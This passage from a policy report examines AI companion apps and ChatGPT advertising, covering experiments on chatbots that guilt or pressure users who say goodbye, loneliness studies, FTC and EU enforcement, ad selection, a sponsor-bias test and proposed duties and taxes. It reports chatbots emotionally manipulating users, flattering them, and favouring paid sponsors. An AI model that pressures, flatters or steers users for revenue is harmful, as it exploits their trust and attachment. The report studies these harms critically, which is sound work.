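The experiments suggest that three of the five tactics can harm the companies that use them. Restraint, neglect and pressure to respond all raised people's stated intentions to leave the app and to criticise it to others. The hint and "You're leaving already?" raised neither. The abstract's claim that the tactics which extend use also increase the intention to leave is too general, because the tactic that extended use most had no measurable effect on that intention.

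The invented advertising business from the start of this report earned 2 cents per message after costs, or $10 a month from an ordinary user. Suppose she says goodbye once a day for ten months, and each tactic works as well every time as it did in the experiment. The hint would earn the company about $20 extra. The restraint tactic would earn about $8 extra, less than one month's profit, so the company would lose money if the tactic drove her away a month early. With a flat subscription, both tactics would lose money unless they also kept her subscribed for longer.

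Manipulation may therefore be profitable only when it doesn't annoy people. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that users don't notice the hint, but participants rated all five replies, including the hint, as more manipulative than the neutral one. They may have noticed the hint but not minded it enough to leave. If so, a label warning users about the tactic would achieve little. Complaints would also be a poor guide for regulators, because support for suing the company was weak throughout. It averaged 37 out of 100 for restraint, 31 for neglect, and 17 for the hint, which was about the same as for the neutral reply.

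The audit gives some reason to doubt that companies have tuned these replies for profit. The hint, which looks the most profitable, made up only 16% of manipulative replies, while emotional neglect, which held people briefly and repelled them, made up 21%. The models may have been imitating clingy characters from fiction and role-play. The researchers do not know whether the replies come from optimisation, developers' instructions or side effects of training. They also measured people's intention to leave after a single exchange with an imagined app, and people often stay with products they say they would quit.

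### Evidence that companions help

De Freitas also co-wrote a study that found companions reduce loneliness, mainly because users feel heard. According to Goutbeek's summary of the study, a single 15-minute session lowered loneliness in a way that gaming or scrolling through social media does not. Many users also say their companion encourages them to seek out other people.

The longer trial that Goutbeek cites is less encouraging, because it found more attachment but no measurable gain in well-being. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in its internal activity. Of their 3,534 British participants (Goutbeek gives 3,532), 2,028 talked to one version for five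 to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and the rest talked to one version only once.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People's sadness at the end of conversations increased over time, and it increased faster with the warm versions, even as people felt less understood. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and the warmest model put people off.

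Both studies can be right, since a chat may relieve loneliness for an evening without leaving anyone better off over a month. The trial recruited a cross-section of adults, so it may understate both the benefit to very lonely people and the harm to very heavy users. It suggests that short-term ratings overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot later, so a company that chooses its model from first impressions will choose one that is too warm.

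### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The American law that most obviously covers these apps is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

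The deception test suits false marketing better than the messages companion apps send when users say goodbye. "I need you" is untrue, but a company can argue that its users know they are talking to software, and a message like "I want to say one more thing" need not be untrue.

An unfairness claim fits better because it requires no false statement, but the injury is hard to show. The most effective reply in the experiment took up 82 seconds of people's time, and they had an exit button in front of them. The FTC can add up small injuries across many consumers. Its case would be stronger with evidence that repeated pressure deepens dependence, but nobody has yet tested this for farewells. The third condition is easier to meet. Companions may relieve loneliness, but Flourish offers company without pressuring users to stay, so that benefit does not justify the practice.

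Even a successful case would change incentives slowly, because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates it.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI to provide information, but not the makers of Replika or Chai (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). It asked how the companies "monetize user engagement", how they test for harm before and after release, and how they enforce age limits. Answers to the first question could show how far revenue drives design, which outsiders can only infer. The orders are part of a study, not an enforcement case, and the agency does not appear to have published any findings.

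In July 2026 the FTC moved in a different direction, proposing a policy under which developers probably deceive consumers if they "steer" a model's answers towards goals that users don't expect. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* says the policy targets companies that alter answers to comply with state AI laws. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the proposal identifies no deceived consumer and that the First Amendment protects steering as a form of editing.

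Taken literally, the theory would also cover a company that advertises its chatbot as a caring friend but trains it to maximise retention. But under the proposal, a company could avoid liability by clearly disclosing its other goals, so it could state that its app aims to keep users chatting and leave the app unchanged.

The FTC also confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), early reports did not describe the conduct under investigation, so there is no evidence yet that the investigation concerns companion design.

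### Replika: a complaint and a fine

Advocacy groups have asked the FTC to act against Replika. Their 67-page complaint (Mills 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*) accuses Replika's maker, Luka, of deceptive marketing and of designing the app to foster emotional dependence. The complaint comes closer to addressing the conduct in the farewell study than any action a regulator has taken. But its allegations are unproven, and the FTC has no duty to pursue them.

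Italy's data protection authority went further, but on narrower grounds, when it fined Luka €5 million in 2025 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for processing users' data, had given users an inadequate privacy notice, and had no effective way of keeping children out, even though Luka said the service was not for them.

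The authority fined Luka over its notice, legal basis and age checks, not over manipulation. It did not rule on guilt-inducing messages, emotional dependence or Replika's use of engagement as a goal. Luka could therefore correct every fault the authority identified without changing how the companion behaves towards adults. The fine is also modest, roughly equal to Character.AI's revenue in its best month.

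Data protection law could still affect incentives in another way, because intimate conversations are themselves an asset. They were part of the package that Character.AI auctioned in bankruptcy. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the winning bid for its app, models and user accounts at over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of that was in cash. A court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, according to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026).

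State attorneys general moved to block the sale in November. They say the data include chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). In an earlier filing, they warned that a buyer could undo Character.AI's voluntary restrictions on minors' access (Illinois Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*). If a court barred the transfer of such chats, companies would have less reason to coax users into sharing private information, though they could still use the chats for training and for targeting advertisements.

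### Starting from the relationship

The Columbia law professor Clare Huntington argues that regulation of AI companions should begin with users' attachment to them, because that attachment makes people vulnerable. She thinks consumer law, which focuses on transactions, and data protection law, which focuses on flows of information, both miss what matters to the user. Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* quotes her as calling AI companionship "a new kind of relationship", which people will misunderstand if the law treats the chatbot only as a product or only as a service.

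Family law already deals with relationships in which one side has power over the other. According to the summary in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions*, Huntington draws on its rules about power imbalances, abuse and neglect, on licensing and gatekeeping, and on its safeguards for minors. This approach accounts for the farewell study better than the FTC's tests do. Eighty-two seconds is a trivial consumer injury, but a partner who answers every goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!" is behaving badly however little time it takes, and the harm comes from the repetition. Rules based on the relationship would also cover general-purpose chatbots. In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, a third of British adults had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, and far more had used a general-purpose chatbot than a dedicated companion app.

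Huntington (2025), in *AI Companions and the Lessons of Family Law*, acknowledges the benefits of AI companions and does not want to abolish them. She also draws political lessons from family law, which suggests working through the states rather than Congress or federal agencies, and shows that rules protecting minors win wider acceptance than rules for adults. Several states have since banned manipulative retention tactics by statute.

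The analogy has limits. In a family, the person who exerts the pressure is usually held responsible for it. A companion has no interests or money, and the company that profits from the relationship is not a party to it, so a court would still need product or consumer law to reach the company's revenue. Family courts are also reluctant to interfere in competent adults' intimate choices, and a company could use that reluctance in its defence. Someone would have to decide when a user's habit of asking ChatGPT for advice has become a relationship. And if legislators protect only minors, which is politically easier, they will leave out the participants in the farewell experiments, who were all adults.

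## Advertising in ChatGPT and proposals to restrict it

People who use chatbots for companionship mostly use general-purpose ones, and the most popular of these, ChatGPT, began showing ads in 2026. On 16 January Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced that ads would appear at the bottom of answers for American users of the free version and of Go, an $8-a-month subscription. Fortune (2026) noted that Google had insisted two days earlier that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app.

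The test began on 9 February with a select group of brands. Each had to commit at least $200,000, according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026). In May OpenAI let businesses buy ads directly through an online tool, and on 31 August it announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that advertising was generating revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. That figure projects recent revenue over twelve months, so OpenAI had not yet earned that sum. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, the ads reached 89 countries, and over 100,000 advertisers had used them since the launch. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives a total of 83 countries, but adding the 26 new countries to its September figure of 63 makes 89.

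Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's income. SiliconANGLE reports that the company was heading for total annualised revenue of more than $40 billion. Ad revenue of $1 billion would be about 2.5% of that. OpenAI wants $2.5 billion in ad revenue by the end of the year.

### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ads are selected for ChatGPT. One system writes the answer, and a second, with its own models and code, handles the ads. The second system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) and uses them to find ads that might match. A language model then reads the conversation and selects candidates. Further checks remove ads that are ineligible, irrelevant or unlikely to engage the user, and an auction sets the placement and price. A final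 check can suppress an ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late.

The winning ad appears below the answer, with a neutral introduction written by another model. The model that writes the answer therefore needs no information about who paid.

### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that ads do not influence answers, that every ad is labelled "sponsored" and is separate from the answer, and that advertisers never see users' chats, memories or personal details. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. Users can switch off personalisation or delete their advertising data. Free users can also refuse ads, but then they get fewer messages a day.

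The promise about data covers what OpenAI gives to advertisers, but OpenAI itself can use a good deal of data to target ads. Its system can match ads to the current conversation, past chats and earlier clicks. Advertisers also send OpenAI data through customer lists and a "pixel", a piece of code on their websites that reports what visitors do there. OpenAI may therefore know both what a user has confided in a chat and what she has bought elsewhere.

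Other chatbots may leak information more directly. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan and Vekaria, 2026) examined the network traffic of 20 popular chatbots and found that 17 shared information with at least one outside company. Three sent readable text from conversations to a Microsoft analytics service. A law that copied only OpenAI's promise about advertisers would not cover that kind of sharing.

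OpenAI also said in February that it would not show ads to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18, or near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. By August it was accepting some health and finance ads and had changed its advertising rules four times since March, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026).

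This does not necessarily break the February promise, which concerned where ads appear, not what they sell. But the distinction matters little in practice. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that WeightWatchers found new customers through ChatGPT 15.3% more cheaply than through its usual search advertising. For a user with an eating disorder, a weight-loss ad under a request for low-calorie recipes is next to a health topic, even if the request is not obviously about health.

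By October, OpenAI said its safeguards were "helping keep" ads out of emotionally vulnerable contexts, a more modest and perhaps more honest claim than the one it made in February. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how a language model could reliably tell which of billions of personal questions are sensitive.

### Who sees the ads

Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, examine who receives these ads. They had published an audit with Ro Encarnación in August, described in Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The researchers created 91 fake accounts representing people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up, and ran more than 127,000 conversations from 335 prompts. They collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, about one ad per 35 conversations.

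Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods received more ads, regardless of racial group. The odds of receiving an ad fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income, so an account from a neighbourhood where that income was $50,000 higher had odds about a third as high. The researchers found no significant link with race, but they warn that their sample was too small to settle the question.

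The audit did not establish why income mattered. Advertisers may have targeted poorer areas, or the simulated users may have talked about different things. The audit did support OpenAI's claim that the ads were clearly separate from the answers.

When people ask about products, ads may be more common than the audit suggests. *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the marketing company Evertune found ads in about 13% of more than 400,000 responses. The two studies used different prompts, and Evertune sells services to advertisers.

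### The first risk: sponsors who bias the answer

The Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* recalls that before Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, sold any advertising, they wrote that search engines funded by it would be biased against consumers. A biased chatbot could do more damage than a biased list of links, because it gives one recommendation and the reasons for it.

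In *Ads that talk back* (2025), Tang, Sun and colleagues tested whether people would notice personalised product ads in a chatbot's replies. They built a chatbot and had 179 participants use a version with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. People struggled to detect the ads, and they rated the replies with unlabelled ads more highly. When they learned what the chatbot had been doing, they called it manipulative and intrusive.

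OpenAI defends its own system by citing its March report that the ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics". That is reassuring about labelled ads below an answer, which users can see and judge. The same result would mean little for sponsored content within the answer itself, because users who don't notice an ad have no reason to trust the chatbot less.

AI models will often favour a sponsor if the company running them asks. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment in which Wu and colleagues gave 23 leading models a mild instruction to favour a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Most of the models recommended it. The experiment does not show that any company gives its models such an instruction.

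*Just Ask for a Table* repeated the test on twelve models and tried four prompts users might type to protect themselves. Asking for the options in a table was enough to counter the sponsored recommendation, and the request took only about thirty tokens (a token is a word or part of one). This easy defence presumably works because a table puts the two prices side by side. But users have to suspect a problem before they ask for a table, and most of Tang and colleagues' participants didn't suspect one.

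ChatGPT's present design avoids this risk, but newer ad formats bring it closer. In September OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which let a user who clicks an ad start a conversation with a chatbot that the business sponsors. The user has chosen to talk to an advertiser, so this differs from a hidden ad, but the sponsored chatbot has the same fluent manner as ChatGPT. OpenAI also says it will explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), which compares companies' official policies, notes that in some markets Google places ads within its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results.

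### The second risk: revenue that rewards longer or more intimate conversations

Ad revenue can shape a chatbot's answers even if the answers contain no ads and separate code handles the ads. This would happen if the company chose between versions of its model by how much money each brings in, much as OpenAI chose the April 2025 update partly by how often users came back.

People in advertising say openly that long conversations appeal to them. Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising* explains that when a user asks how to get around Disney World without a car, without saying she wants to buy anything, a chatbot can ask where she is staying, whether she has children with her and what she can afford. Each answer makes the next ad easier to target. When a conversation has no commercial content, the system can use data about the user from elsewhere.

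Mobile Dev Memo mentions a reported price for ChatGPT ads of $60 per thousand views in the spring, or 6 cents a view. If 13% of responses carry an ad, as Evertune found in June, an average response earns about 0.8 cents. The hypothetical advertising business earned 3 cents a message and spent 1 cent on computing. If it earned only 0.8 cents, it would lose money on every extra message, so making the bot clingier would reduce its profit.

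This is a rough estimate, because the price and the frequency come from different months and OpenAI's real costs are unknown. It suggests that mere chatter currently earns OpenAI little, and that the reward will grow if computing gets cheaper or ads more frequent. Mobile Dev Memo's other figure, that ChatGPT earns about $1 a year in advertising per weekly user, also suggests a weak reward now with a lot of room for growth.

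Payment has also shifted away from views, and by the end of August most campaigns paid for clicks or for results such as a purchase. A company paid by the click earns money when a conversation leads to shopping, not when its chatbot spends an hour consoling someone. For example, a long chat about insomnia becomes valuable when the chatbot asks whether the user has thought about her mattress.

Personal conversations with ChatGPT may directly generate less advertising revenue than critics fear. An OpenAI spokesperson told AdExchanger that ChatGPT shows ads only when they are relevant, so people who use it mainly for personal conversations may see none. But those conversations can still increase ad revenue indirectly. OpenAI uses a person's wider ChatGPT activity to choose ads where the country and the user's settings allow it, and a user who is attached to the chatbot will also use it for shopping.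 A former OpenAI researcher, whom Goutbeek quotes, warned on resigning that advertising built on an archive of such personal disclosures creates a potential for manipulation "that we do not have the tools to understand".

So far, the second risk rests on an argument about incentives. The audit by Friedler and her colleagues counted ads, and none of the studies described here measured whether ChatGPT became clingier or more inquisitive after February. Measuring this would be useful, and OpenAI has the data to do it.

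### Do subscriptions align the company with the user?

Goutbeek's case for restricting ads depends on subscriptions replacing them. He argues that every prompt from a subscriber uses computing power that the company pays for, so its ideal customer gets the most value from the least use, and its interests broadly align with the user's. Under advertising, in his view, the company benefits from more use, and its interests conflict with the user's.

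He is right about individual messages but too optimistic about the customer relationship, because a company that charges a flat fee still profits from whatever keeps the customer subscribed. ChatGPT carried no ads when OpenAI released the update that made it flatter users, and Replika, which sells premium features, often responded to goodbyes by pressuring users to stay.

Free users cost a subscription business money now but may subscribe later, so the company also has a reason to make them feel that they can't do without the product. Limits on free messages strengthen that reason, because users who feel attached to the product are more likely to pay when they run out of messages.

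ChatGPT earns money from both advertising and subscriptions. Ads bring in revenue from people who won't subscribe, and ad-free use is one benefit of the more expensive plans. A ban on advertising would remove one financial incentive for manipulation, but the incentive to sell subscriptions would remain.

### Goutbeek's two bans

Goutbeek's main proposal for the European Union is to restrict advertising on AI products that people use for emotional or therapeutic purposes. To run ads, a company would have to show that its product neither responds to therapeutic concerns nor simulates empathy.

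The test depends on how people use a product, not on how the company markets it, so it is much broader than it sounds. Goutbeek cites a finding that GPT-5 offers to continue in 99% of cases when a user reports mental distress. ChatGPT would plainly fail the test, and so would nearly any general-purpose chatbot with a pleasant manner. In practice, the rule would ban ads throughout ChatGPT, even next to answers about cooking.

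OpenAI decides whether to block ads separately for each conversation. This allows ads in conversations about things like recipes, but it also lets the company profit in later conversations from an attachment built in earlier ones. Goutbeek's proposal would remove that profit. However, a company might respond by keeping the ads and making its chatbot turn distressed people away. Some of those people would be better off seeing a doctor, but others would have nobody else to talk to.

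If the broad ban is politically impossible, Goutbeek would settle for a ban on paid influence inside AI-generated answers. He thinks this is a good time for it because no major provider puts sponsored content into a chatbot's answers, so no company would be defending existing revenue. He also doubts that voluntary promises will last. Facebook once promised its users strong control over their data, and OpenAI gave up its non-profit structure when it needed investors.

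The narrow ban is worth having because it would make the most important of OpenAI's promises a legal duty, at almost no cost to the company, and would bind competitors that have promised nothing. Legislators would have to decide how it applies to a few difficult cases, such as Google's ads within AI Overviews and Sponsored Agents. The ban should also cover sales commissions, since a company that earns a share of each purchase made through its chatbot has the same incentive to have it recommend the more expensive flight as a company that sells advertising. Because payments leave records, this rule would be easier to enforce than one about manipulation in general.

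The narrow ban deals only with the first risk. A company could obey it and still train its model to lengthen conversations that lead to clicks. The broad ban deals with both risks to the extent that advertising causes them. A tax on ad revenue would fall between the two bans, since it would make ads less profitable without forbidding them.

In the United States, Senator Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act and the CHATBOT Act both contain clauses on advertising. A ban on ads for minors would change little in ChatGPT, because OpenAI says it already shows them none. It would have more effect on companies without such a policy, and on how accurately OpenAI estimates users' ages.

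### The argument from free access

OpenAI argues that advertising pays for free and cheap access to a costly product that more than a billion people use. It also argues that ads can be useful in themselves, because people often come to ChatGPT while deciding what to buy, and a small business they have never heard of may have what they need.

Ads currently pay for little of OpenAI's costs. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that OpenAI took in $20 billion in 2025, before it sold any ads, and that its computing is estimated to have cost more than $9 billion. Ads bring in $1 billion a year, and subscribers, business customers and investors cover the rest. The argument for ads is stronger when it concerns the future, because investors will want their money back and a free service that loses money on every user cannot continue forever.

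Goutbeek replies that the objection should not be overstated. If AI therapy works, companies should have it tested and approved as a medical device, and health services should provide it. If it doesn't work, losing free access to it is no injustice. But this reply addresses only therapy, and the objection to his ban is broader. A ban that covers all of ChatGPT would also affect a student who wants help with algebra and a tenant who wants to understand an eviction notice, and no health service will provide that help.

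OpenAI already offers free access to ChatGPT without ads, but users who choose it get fewer daily messages. A ban on ads would therefore probably shrink the free service rather than end it. Legislators ought to ask OpenAI how much it would shrink, since the company has not published that figure.

People with little money would still have the most to lose from a ban, because they are the least able to buy a subscription. If the audit's result holds for real users, poorer people also see the most ads, so they would have the most to gain as well.

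Anthropic, by contrast, promises that its chatbot Claude will not show sponsored links beside conversations, let advertisers influence its answers or include product placements that users haven't asked for. It argues that advertising would spoil Claude as a place to think and work. It advertised this policy in February with films titled "Betrayal", "Deception", "Treachery" and "Violation" and the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Sam Altman responded that OpenAI would not put ads into ChatGPT's answers either.

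Anthropic's choice shows that a leading company can do without advertising, but not that every company can, because Anthropic sells largely to businesses and has far fewer free users to support. Its promise is also voluntary, like OpenAI's. Goutbeek, who distrusts both, points out that Anthropic has already dropped a safety pledge.

### A duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty applies wherever the interests of company and user conflict, including in ways that no legislator has thought of, whereas a ban has to name a practice in advance. The best-known version comes from *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), by the Yale law professor Jack Balkin. A fiduciary is someone, such as a doctor or a lawyer, whom the law requires to act in a client's interest because the client depends on them and can't easily check their work. Balkin argued that some online companies are in a similar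 position because they invite trust and know a great deal about their users, who know little about them.

Balkin wanted lighter duties for these companies than for doctors. He accepted that they could make money from personal data but objected to their using it to manipulate people or betray their trust. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose a stricter duty in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), which would forbid a company from processing data or designing its tools in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust it. *Legislating Data Loyalty* (2022) adds specific rules for the situations where betrayal is most likely, such as personalisation and attempts to influence people, so that courts do not have to start from an abstract principle.

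Under either version of the duty of loyalty, the chatbot in Wu and colleagues' flight example is clearly disloyal if it recommends a ticket at twice the price because the airline has paid, even if everything it says about the flight is true. Balkin would probably accept a labelled grocery ad below a recipe. Under Richards and Hartzog's rule, it would depend on how the company chose the ad, and an ad based on last month's conversation about drinking would be hard to defend. The duty is most valuable when applied to the second risk. If a company releases the version of its model that earns more from ads, knowing that another version gave users better advice, it has put its own interest first, and its test records will contain the evidence.

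Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that American company directors already owe duties to shareholders, who profit from the conduct that loyalty to users would rule out. They doubted that a business built on targeted advertising could meaningfully put users first, and feared that giving companies the respectable title of fiduciary would distract legislators from changing the business model. Balkin replied that a statutory duty would bind a company like any other law, and that shareholders have no right to unlawful profits.

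Balkin has the stronger legal argument, but Khan and Pozen's practical doubt remains, because under a vague duty a company can easily claim that whatever it does is what users want. The duty fits chatbots better than the social networks these scholars had in mind, because someone who asks ChatGPT which flight to take is asking for advice, and people have fairly firm expectations of an adviser.

Goutbeek proposes a duty of care instead. Companies whose products people use in emotionally sensitive ways would have to bring in clinical expertise, monitor what happens to users and direct them to professional help when they need it. The two duties address different failures. A company could carefully test how its chatbot handles a crisis and then choose, from the versions that passed, the one that generated the most sales.

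A duty of loyalty also suits the problem of profitable manipulation because courts can traditionally make a disloyal fiduciary hand over what it gained, even if the client can't prove a loss. A user who bought the more expensive flight would not have to show what a better adviser would have told her. But if a company is caught only one time in ten and returns only that gain, it keeps the gains from the other nine. To make disloyalty unprofitable, a legislature would have to add penalties of at least nine times the gain, or give regulators enough access to companies' test records to catch it more often.

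## Taxing digital advertising: Maryland's law and proposals to go further

A tax on digital advertising is easier to apply than a duty of loyalty because the state doesn't have to prove disloyalty. It is also much less precise, since companies pay a share of their advertising revenue whether or not they have manipulated anyone. In 2021 Maryland became the first American state to adopt such a tax, though it did so to fund schools. Some economists want far higher rates, which would make advertising less profitable.

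### How Maryland's tax works

Maryland taxes the revenue that large companies earn from digital advertising in the state. A company owes the tax if it takes in at least $100 million a year worldwide, from any source, and at least $1 million from digital advertising in Maryland. Its worldwide revenue sets the rate, which starts at 2.5% and rises to 5% above $1 billion, 7.5% above $5 billion and 10% above $15 billion. To find the Maryland share of its advertising revenue, the company compares the number of devices that accessed its ads in Maryland with the number everywhere, according to *Technical Bulletin No. 59* (2025) from the Comptroller of Maryland, the state's tax collector. Broadcasters and news organisations are exempt.

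The legislature's analysts expected the tax to raise up to $250 million a year for the state's education plan, according to Conduit Street's *Fourth Circuit Strikes Down “Pass-Through” Ban in Maryland’s Digital Ad Tax* (2025). The tax software company Avalara (2026) puts actual receipts at about $535.5 million through July 2026, or roughly $120 million a year, which the state has left unspent. A state that relies on revenue from an advertising tax to fund its schools has little reason to discourage advertising.

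The bulletin does not mention chatbots, but its definitions appear to cover the ads in ChatGPT. Maryland taxes visual ads that are "programmatic", meaning that software places them automatically. Software selects ChatGPT's ads and displays them below the answer. An automated ad that blended into the answer would probably be taxed too, because the Comptroller of Maryland includes "native" advertising. An ad that a chatbot only read aloud would not be taxed, because the tax does not cover audio.

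OpenAI would owe the top rate of 10%, since its total revenue exceeds $15 billion. If 1% of the devices that showed its ads were in Maryland, it would owe $1 million on $1 billion of ad revenue. That is 0.1%, too little to influence how OpenAI trains a model it offers worldwide. Character.AI would have owed nothing, because even at the rate of its best month, its revenue was less than $64 million a year.

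### The court cases

Maryland also forbade companies to pass the tax on to advertisers as a separate fee, surcharge or line on the bill, although they could still raise their prices. The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups sued, arguing that the state only wanted to protect itself from criticism (Bloomberg Tax's *Maryland Ad Tax Provision Falls to First Amendment Challenge* (2025)). On 15 August 2025 a federal appeals court unanimously struck down the ban because it restricted what companies could tell customers about price increases (National Law Review's *Fourth Circuit Strikes Down Maryland’s Digital Ad Tax “Pass-Through” Ban* (2025)), but the tax itself stayed in force.

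The challenge to the tax itself took longer. A Maryland judge ruled against the tax, but in 2023 the state's Supreme Court set that judgment aside because the companies had not first gone through the state's administrative process (TaxProf Blog, *Maryland Digital Ad Tax Rulings Shift Debate to What Comes Next*, 2026). On 14 August 2026 the Maryland Tax Court, an administrative tribunal, ruled for Apple, Google and Peacock TV and ordered the state to refund their 2022 payments with interest.

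The Maryland Tax Court based its decision in *Apple Inc. v. Comptroller of Maryland* (2026) mainly on the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a federal law that bars states from taxing online commerce unless they also tax similar transactions offline. Maryland does not tax billboards or newspaper ads. The Comptroller argued that automated advertising is a new kind of business, but the court held that all advertising has the same purpose, which is to get people to do something.

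The court also found that the tax violated the US Constitution's protection of interstate commerce and its guarantee of due process, because the rate depends on revenue earned outside Maryland. In the court's example, two companies each earn $10 million from digital ads in the state, but the one with worldwide revenue of $100 million owes $250,000, while the one with just over $15 billion owes $1 million. In one of the three decisions, the court also found that the exemption for news and broadcasting violated the First Amendment (PwC's *Maryland Tax Court finds digital advertising tax invalid in three refund cases* (2026)).

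Maryland is appealing, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *Maryland Fight for Digital Ad Tax is Not Over—Yet*. The outcome matters to Illinois, Utah and Washington, which have passed similar taxes. Utah's comes closest to treating advertising as a harm. From January 2027, the state will tax large companies' receipts from targeted ads there at 4.7% and spend some of the money on youth mental health. The tax's sponsor told FOX 13 News that the companies were "targeting our kids" (*Utah sued over its new digital targeted advertising tax*). A taxpayers' association sued Utah over the tax in July 2026.

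The Maryland Tax Court said it might have decided differently if Maryland had taxed all advertising. Hawaii and New Mexico generally do so, according to Avalara. Such a tax would be safer in court but less targeted, because it would tax billboard ads at the same rate as ads in a chatbot that has personal information about the user, such as details of their divorce.

### What a tax does to the reward for one more message

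The hypothetical chatbot from the start of this report earns 3 cents in advertising revenue and spends 1 cent on computing per message, so 100 extra messages bring in $2 after costs.

| Tax | Company's gain from 100 extra messages |
|---|---|
| None | $2.00 |
| 10% of revenue (Maryland's top rate) | $1.70 |
| 50% of revenue | $0.50 |
| 70% of revenue | –$0.10 |
| 50% of profit | $1.00 |
| 70% of profit | $0.60 |

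If a message earns r and costs c, a revenue tax at rate t leaves the company a profit of (1 − t)r − c, which reaches zero when t = 1 − c/r, or about 67% here. A profit tax leaves (1 − t)(r − c), which stays positive at any rate below 100%. A profit tax therefore reduces the gain from making a bot clingier, but the clingier bot still earns more than the ordinary one.

A revenue tax can make extra messages unprofitable only because the company spends money to process each one. If computing costs fell to 0.2 cents a message, the company would gain 0.7 cents per message after a 70% tax and would again want users to chat more.

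The tax would also give the company more reason to steer conversations towards shopping, where ads earn the most. At a 70% rate, a message that brings in 3 cents loses money, but one that brings in 10 cents still makes a profit of 2 cents.

### Taxes designed to drive companies away from advertising

Acemoglu and Johnson, in *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, propose a flat 50% tax on digital advertising revenue once a company's annual ad revenue passes $500 million. The tax would initially apply to revenue in the United States. They would tax revenue rather than profits because multinational companies can too easily move profits to tax havens. Subscriptions would be exempt, since the aim is to make companies switch to them. They argue that breaking up the big platforms would not be enough, because the resulting smaller companies would keep the same business model.

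The case for going further rests on examples from social media, including Facebook's role in spreading hatred in Myanmar, and on the assumption that subscription revenue depends on the product's lasting quality. That assumption is weaker for companion apps, whose subscribers may keep paying because they are attached to the companion.

The economist Paul Romer had earlier proposed a progressive version. A company would pay nothing on its first $5 billion of American digital ad revenue, 5% in the next bracket and more than 70% on anything above $60 billion. His main concern is the political power of Google and Facebook, so he wants companies to avoid the tax, either by moving to subscriptions or by splitting up. Splitting a company with $60 billion in ad revenue into two equal companies would reduce the total tax from about $22 billion to $10 billion a year.

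Romer assumes customers will pay for digital services they value, and cites Netflix and Duolingo as examples. Duolingo is an awkward example because it is known for using streaks to get users to return every day.

Neither proposal was designed for chatbots. With ad revenue of $1 billion a year, OpenAI would owe at most $250 million under Acemoglu and Johnson's plan, if the 50% rate applies only to revenue above the threshold. It would owe nothing under Romer's plan, even if it reached its target of $2.5 billion. Ad-funded companion apps the size of Character.AI would owe nothing under either.

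### A model in which ads mislead some users

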